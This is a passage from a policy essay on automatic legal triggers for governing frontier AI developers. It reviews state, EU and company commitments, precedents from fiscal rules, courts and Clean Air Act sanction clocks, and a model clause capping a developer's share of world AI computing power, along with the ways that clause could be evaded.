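The California law requires a large developer to follow its published framework, so a voluntary trigger in that framework is enforceable for as long as the company keeps it. But the company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the state could have done little to stop Anthropic from dropping a commitment to pause. Anthropic also meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which may limit how much of the Responsible Scaling Policy California can enforce. The law still prohibits materially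 false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger version of the act, which banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

The EU code is the closest to an enforceable pause. Companies sign it voluntarily and each defines what risk is acceptable, but they promise not to go ahead if the risk is higher. The AI Act, with its presumption based on training computation, backs the code and also allows the Commission to restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Fines can also be much larger in the EU. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe €900 million there, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

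A federal law might replace the state ones. In June Amodei called for mandatory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A draft bill by Anthropic leaked that autumn, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

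### Benefits tied to measured disruption

Some proposals would trigger help for people instead of limits on companies. An April 2026 OpenAI policy paper suggested expanding the safety net automatically when measures of disruption pass set levels. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, has proposed an "AI Dividend" whose payments to the public would also depend on the disruption AI causes. Both proposals fit Skladany's idea of laws that adapt automatically, but they leave open who would choose the metrics. An AI company has an incentive to favor a measure that rises slowly, especially if it would have to pay for the benefits.

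American unemployment insurance shows why that choice matters. Under a trigger in federal law, a state pays extra weeks of benefits when its insured unemployment rate is at least 5 percent and at least 120 percent of the average for the same season in the two previous years. Suppose the rate jumps from 4 to 6 percent and stays there. In the first year it is 150 percent of the earlier average, and in the second year exactly 120 percent, so the benefits continue. In the third year it is 100 percent, and the benefits stop even though the rate has not fallen. Congress has had to loosen the comparison after long recessions. The design suits temporary unemployment, but if AI displaced workers permanently, the extra benefits would stop just as it became clear that their jobs were not coming back.

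A legislature could avoid this by writing a fixed level into the law, having a statistical agency calculate the figure, and reviewing the measure on a set date. It should not let the companies define "disruption", even though they hold much of the data on which tasks AI has taken over.

### No trigger yet for concentrated power

The triggers in these laws and proposals are based on computation, capability, the speed of progress, incidents or lost jobs. No law in force and no prominent bill appears to require a response when a measure of concentrated AI power crosses a threshold. The closest rules are general ones on mergers and digital gatekeepers.

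One reason Anthropic's policy gives for monitoring automated research is that fast progress could disrupt "the global balance of power". At the threshold for automated research, the policy recommends that every developer prevent insiders, including the chief executive, from bypassing the rules on how its models may be used. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is clearly ahead is also a kind of concentration trigger, since it depends on one company having a capability that nobody else has. But the measure on insiders is a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic alone decides whether the commitment to delay applies.

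Limits on capability might reduce concentration if the leaders had to wait at a limit while their rivals caught up, or increase it if only the richest companies could afford the safeguards needed to pass it. Someone would have to measure concentration to know which was happening. California already requires large developers to send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The legislature could require them to add how much computing power they use and how far their best internal model is ahead of the one they sell.

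## How triggers are ignored and what makes them credible

A company or government that a trigger is meant to restrain will look for a way around it. The precedents show seven ways to defeat a trigger:

| Method | An earlier case |
|---|---|
| Move the indicator | An optimistic White House forecast of the 1990 deficit avoided automatic cuts |
| Redefine it | Senate Republicans chose a more favourable baseline for the 2025 tax law |
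| Replace the monitor | Hungary's parliament replaced the members of its fiscal council after the council criticised the budget |
| Withhold the finding | American officials declined to decide whether Egypt's army had carried out a coup |
| Use the escape clause | The European Commission recommended cancelling Portugal's fine at the country's request |
| Respond only in form | EU ministers held hearings on Hungary for years without voting |
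| Repeal the rule | Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause before it came due |

Some of these people had good reasons. For example, fining Portugal might have done more harm than good. A drafter can't block all seven methods completely, because officials sometimes need the same methods to correct a bad trigger.

### A trigger as a chain

A trigger works only if detection, certification, action and effect all succeed. If their chances of success are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the trigger's chance is the product of the four, about 19 percent, even though each step succeeds at least half the time.

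If a default ruling raised the chance of certification by 0.25, to 0.95, the trigger would work about 26 percent of the time. Adding 0.25 instead to the chance that the action has an effect would make it work 28 percent of the time, because an increase of a given size helps most at the step least likely to succeed.

This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, which is unlikely if one party can capture several of them. Suppose that a government allied with the dominant company causes every failure of certification and enforcement, and that it blocks the enforcer whenever it blocks the certifier. Both steps then succeed 60 percent of the time instead of 42, and the whole trigger works 27 percent of the time.

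That is better than 19 percent, but raising the chance of certification to 0.95 no longer helps, because the government still stops the enforcer in every extra case the certifier declares. The failures are also concentrated in the cases where one party has the most power, which are the cases the trigger is meant for. The drafter would do better to add a second enforcer whom that government cannot reach.

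### Tying hands and sinking costs

A trigger deters people only if they expect someone to act on it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a threat or commitment believable. They can tie their hands by arranging to be worse off later if they do not follow through, or they can sink costs by taking on an expense at the start, such as that of mobilising troops.

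A minister who promises on television to open an inquiry at 20 percent is tying their own hands, while a health service that pays a second AI supplier to keep capacity ready is sinking costs. The money already spent may show that the health service is serious, but it doesn't in itself make following through more attractive.

The best kind of sunk cost for a trigger is spending that also makes the response easier to carry out. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops costs money but also improves a country's chances if war comes. In the same way, paying for a second supplier makes it cheaper to leave the first.

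### Do leaders pay for broken threats?

A public promise binds a leader only if someone punishes the leader for breaking it. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for voters punishing leaders this way in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any examples. Leaders seldom made threats so clear that they could not back out. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether the leader had been consistent. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed a hard line punished a leader for abandoning a threat.

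Leaders could also excuse inaction by saying that the opponent's action was not the kind they had meant, that some token gesture had already fulfilled the threat, or that the response would come later. A minister could use the same excuses to avoid opening an inquiry.

*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign leader in a dispute over a US military base. Some read that the leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, while others read that the leader made no threat. The share who thought the leader's own people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower among those who read about the empty threat. The difference was about the same whether the leader's country was a democracy or a dictatorship.

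Part of the disagreement may come from which threats leaders choose to make. If leaders avoid making empty threats that the public would punish severely, the historical record will contain few punishments. But the experiment asked people to guess the opinions of an imaginary public, which is very different from real voters removing a leader, so the historical evidence deserves more weight for triggers. A published threshold and deadline would make a broken promise easier to see, but voters will probably punish it only if they already care about concentrated power.

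### Promises by a state that is about to become stronger

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers the harder problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would have less reason to attack first.

A state's promise may not be credible for two reasons. First, it has to hold after the balance of power has shifted, when other countries may no longer be able to punish the state for breaking it. Second, the state's intentions can change, because new leaders take office or because power changes the existing ones.

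In the basic model, tying hands restrains an aggressive state only if it would lose at least as much by breaking its promise as it would gain. If it values domination at 100 and would lose 40 from a ruined reputation, it will break the promise. Sunk costs work even less well, because an aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one by winning its rivals' trust, and so will accept at least as large a sunk cost to win it.

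Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a state recovers by keeping its word. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. Patell and Guest admit this is far outside current policy, and that a strong enough state might take the chips back by force. They also think much weaker assurances might be enough if rivals are unsure whether such an advantage is possible.

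Similarly, an AI developer might place a deposit with a court that it would lose if it obstructed an inquiry. But a $1 billion deposit that is large enough to deter a company today may be trivial once it is ten times larger, so the deposit would have to grow with the company.

Patell and Guest also show how a definition can fail. American law generally requires a president to end "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress approves them, but in 2011 government lawyers argued that air strikes on Libya did not count as hostilities. One proposed reform would cover combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. A fast attack by AI weapons might meet neither condition.

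### Courts as enforcers

A court might punish a broken promise even if voters rarely do. In *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning*, Schultz and Nie (2012) describe how American judges have treated triggers in the management of public land and water.

In 2007 a federal judge rejected a plan to protect the Delta smelt, a small fish, from two large water projects in California. If fish counts or other signs crossed one of the plan's trigger thresholds, a working group would decide whether to meet. If it met, it could recommend changes, which another team could adopt or reject.

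The following year the same judge accepted the triggers in a plan for salmon and other migratory fish in the same rivers. In one stretch the water had to stay at or below 56 degrees Fahrenheit. If it got warmer, officials had to look for other ways to comply and reopen formal consultations before deciding how much water to deliver that year. These duties were specific and legally binding.

Judges have also stopped agencies from explaining a threshold away. Noise and air pollution from snowmobiles in Yellowstone National Park exceeded the National Park Service's own thresholds several times. The service argued that the thresholds were only early warnings, but it lost in court in 2008 because it had not explained what level would be unacceptable. The Bureau of Land Management ended special protection for the red tree vole in 2003, although its plan had called for about five years of data first.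 A court ruled that the bureau could not make such a change without a new analysis.

Schultz and Nie cite a review of 31 federal court decisions on adaptive management, in which agencies lost more than half. People tend to sue over the plans they think they can defeat, so these losses don't show that most such plans are unlawful.

The judge in the fish cases was enforcing the Endangered Species Act, which prohibits agencies from jeopardising a protected species, but several courts refused to let citizens enforce promises that were not backed by such a law. Promises to monitor were especially weak. One remedy is in the US Army's rules, which make promised protective measures binding and generally prevent a project from starting until the measures are funded.

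### Clocks and citizen suits in the Clean Air Act

The US Clean Air Act combines deadlines, automatic penalties and lawsuits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on air pollution, and states with dirty air must submit plans for meeting them. If EPA finds that a state has not submitted or carried out an adequate plan, the state has a fixed time to fix the problem before penalties apply automatically.

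After 18 months, any large new or expanded factory in the area must remove two tons of pollution elsewhere for every ton it adds. The Federal Highway Administration's *Clean Air Act Sanctions* gives the usual requirement as 1.1 to 1.5 tons. Six months later the area also loses federal money for most road projects, though safety and public transport projects are exempt. If the state's plan was missing or inadequate, EPA must write one within two years of the finding.

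Sanctions have been rare. McCarthy (1997), in *Highway Fund Sanctions for Clean Air Act Violations*, counted 855 notices that started a countdown to sanctions between 1990 and October 1997. Only 14 led to sanctions, and 2 of those cost states highway money. States usually submitted an acceptable plan in time. The threat probably helped, but nobody knows how many states would have complied without it.

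Six of the 14 sanctions are a good example of a self-executing response, because they took effect during a government shutdown, when EPA was closed and nobody was at work to order them. EPA lifted them when it reopened.

The federal plan was easier to defeat. A court ordered EPA to write one for parts of California, and it took effect in February 1995. Many industries considered it draconian, and Congress repealed it within two months.

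EPA's *Status of Active Sanction Clocks under the Clean Air Act* (2026) lists 30 open clocks as of 22 May. Sanctions were in effect for seven, and four of those had passed the date for losing highway money. Sanctions for another three were not yet due. EPA had suspended or deferred the other 20, in most cases because it had proposed to approve a revised plan or because the air now met the standard. Deferral often reflects progress, but it also leaves EPA a lot of discretion. PolicyRisk's *EPA Withdraws Excess Emissions Penalties for States* reports that in July, after a court ruling, EPA withdrew findings against South Dakota and West Virginia, which accounted for two of the seven.

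The sanctions clock starts only when EPA makes a finding, so EPA can also use sanctions selectively. In 2019, EPA threatened California with highway sanctions just after the Trump administration moved to end the state's power to set its own car emission standards, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *EPA Threatens to Make California Transfer Highway Funding to Mass Transit Projects*.

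If EPA misses a mandatory deadline, citizens can sue to force a decision, but the delay uses up lead time. EPA tightened its limit on fine particles in February 2024 and had two years to decide which areas met it. It missed the deadline, and several groups sued on 13 April 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026).

### A model clause

The clause below applies these lessons to frontier concentration in an imaginary country. The numbers are illustrative.

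1. A developer's share is the percentage of the world's AI computing power that it, and any company it controls, uses or has reserved for its own models.
2. The national statistical office publishes each developer's share every quarter, as a range. It may demand records from developers, cloud providers and chip sellers. If it is more than 60 days late, the median of estimates from three named monitors in other countries replaces its figure.
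3. A commissioner, whom only the highest court can remove, rules within 30 days of publication on which thresholds a developer has crossed. If the commissioner does not rule, the midpoint of the range decides.
4. At 15 percent, the developer must disclose its largest training runs and customers. At 20 percent, the competition authority opens a public inquiry within 60 days of publication, and the developer may not complete any acquisition until the inquiry reports. At 30 percent, the developer must let customers move their data and rivals connect to its services, unless it proves that customers can already switch easily. A break-up needs a vote of parliament.
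5. Any customer, competitor or regional government may ask a court to order a step that is overdue.
6. Parliament may cancel a response for one year by a recorded vote. Cancelling disclosure or an inquiry takes a two-thirds majority, and cancelling the duties at 30 percent takes a simple majority.
7. Independent reviewers revise the definitions and thresholds every three years, and their changes take effect unless parliament rejects them. The clause lapses after ten years unless parliament renews it, but not while any developer is above 20 percent. A repeal takes effect after two years.

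On Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, the clause would at most have required disclosure from OpenAI.

### Attacking the clause

A developer could manipulate the indicator by having a friendly company train a model on that company's chips, then taking an exclusive license to the model. The chips would not count as the developer's because the company is formally independent. The clause would also miss a developer that became dominant by using fewer chips more efficiently.

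A developer could try to redefine the indicator by arguing that older chips also count as AI computing power. If counting them added a third to the world total, a share of 24 percent would fall to 18 percent. The reviewers can settle the definition only every three years, and companies will lobby them.

A government would gain less from replacing the head of the statistical office or cutting its budget than Hungary's did, because foreign estimates take over if the office's figures are late. A captured office could still prevent this by publishing false figures on time. The foreign monitors could expose a large error, but somebody would still have to persuade a court to act on it.

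A commissioner who wanted to protect the developer would promptly rule that a range of 17 to 24 percent does not cross the threshold, because withholding the finding now leads to a ruling by default. Judges might well defer to the commissioner's ruling.

The override is a strong safeguard against a narrow majority, but a government with two-thirds of the seats could cancel the inquiry every year.

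The authority could open an inquiry as a formality and ask no difficult questions. The ban on acquisitions gives a developer that wants to buy other companies a reason to help the inquiry end sooner, but a developer that grows by building its own data centres can wait for years. The clause could set a deadline for the report, and a court could enforce it, but neither could ensure that the report was good.

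Repeal is the hardest attack to stop. In most countries, parliament can repeal an ordinary law and the two-year delay on the same day. A constitution or a treaty could protect the delay, but would also make mistakes in the clause harder to correct.
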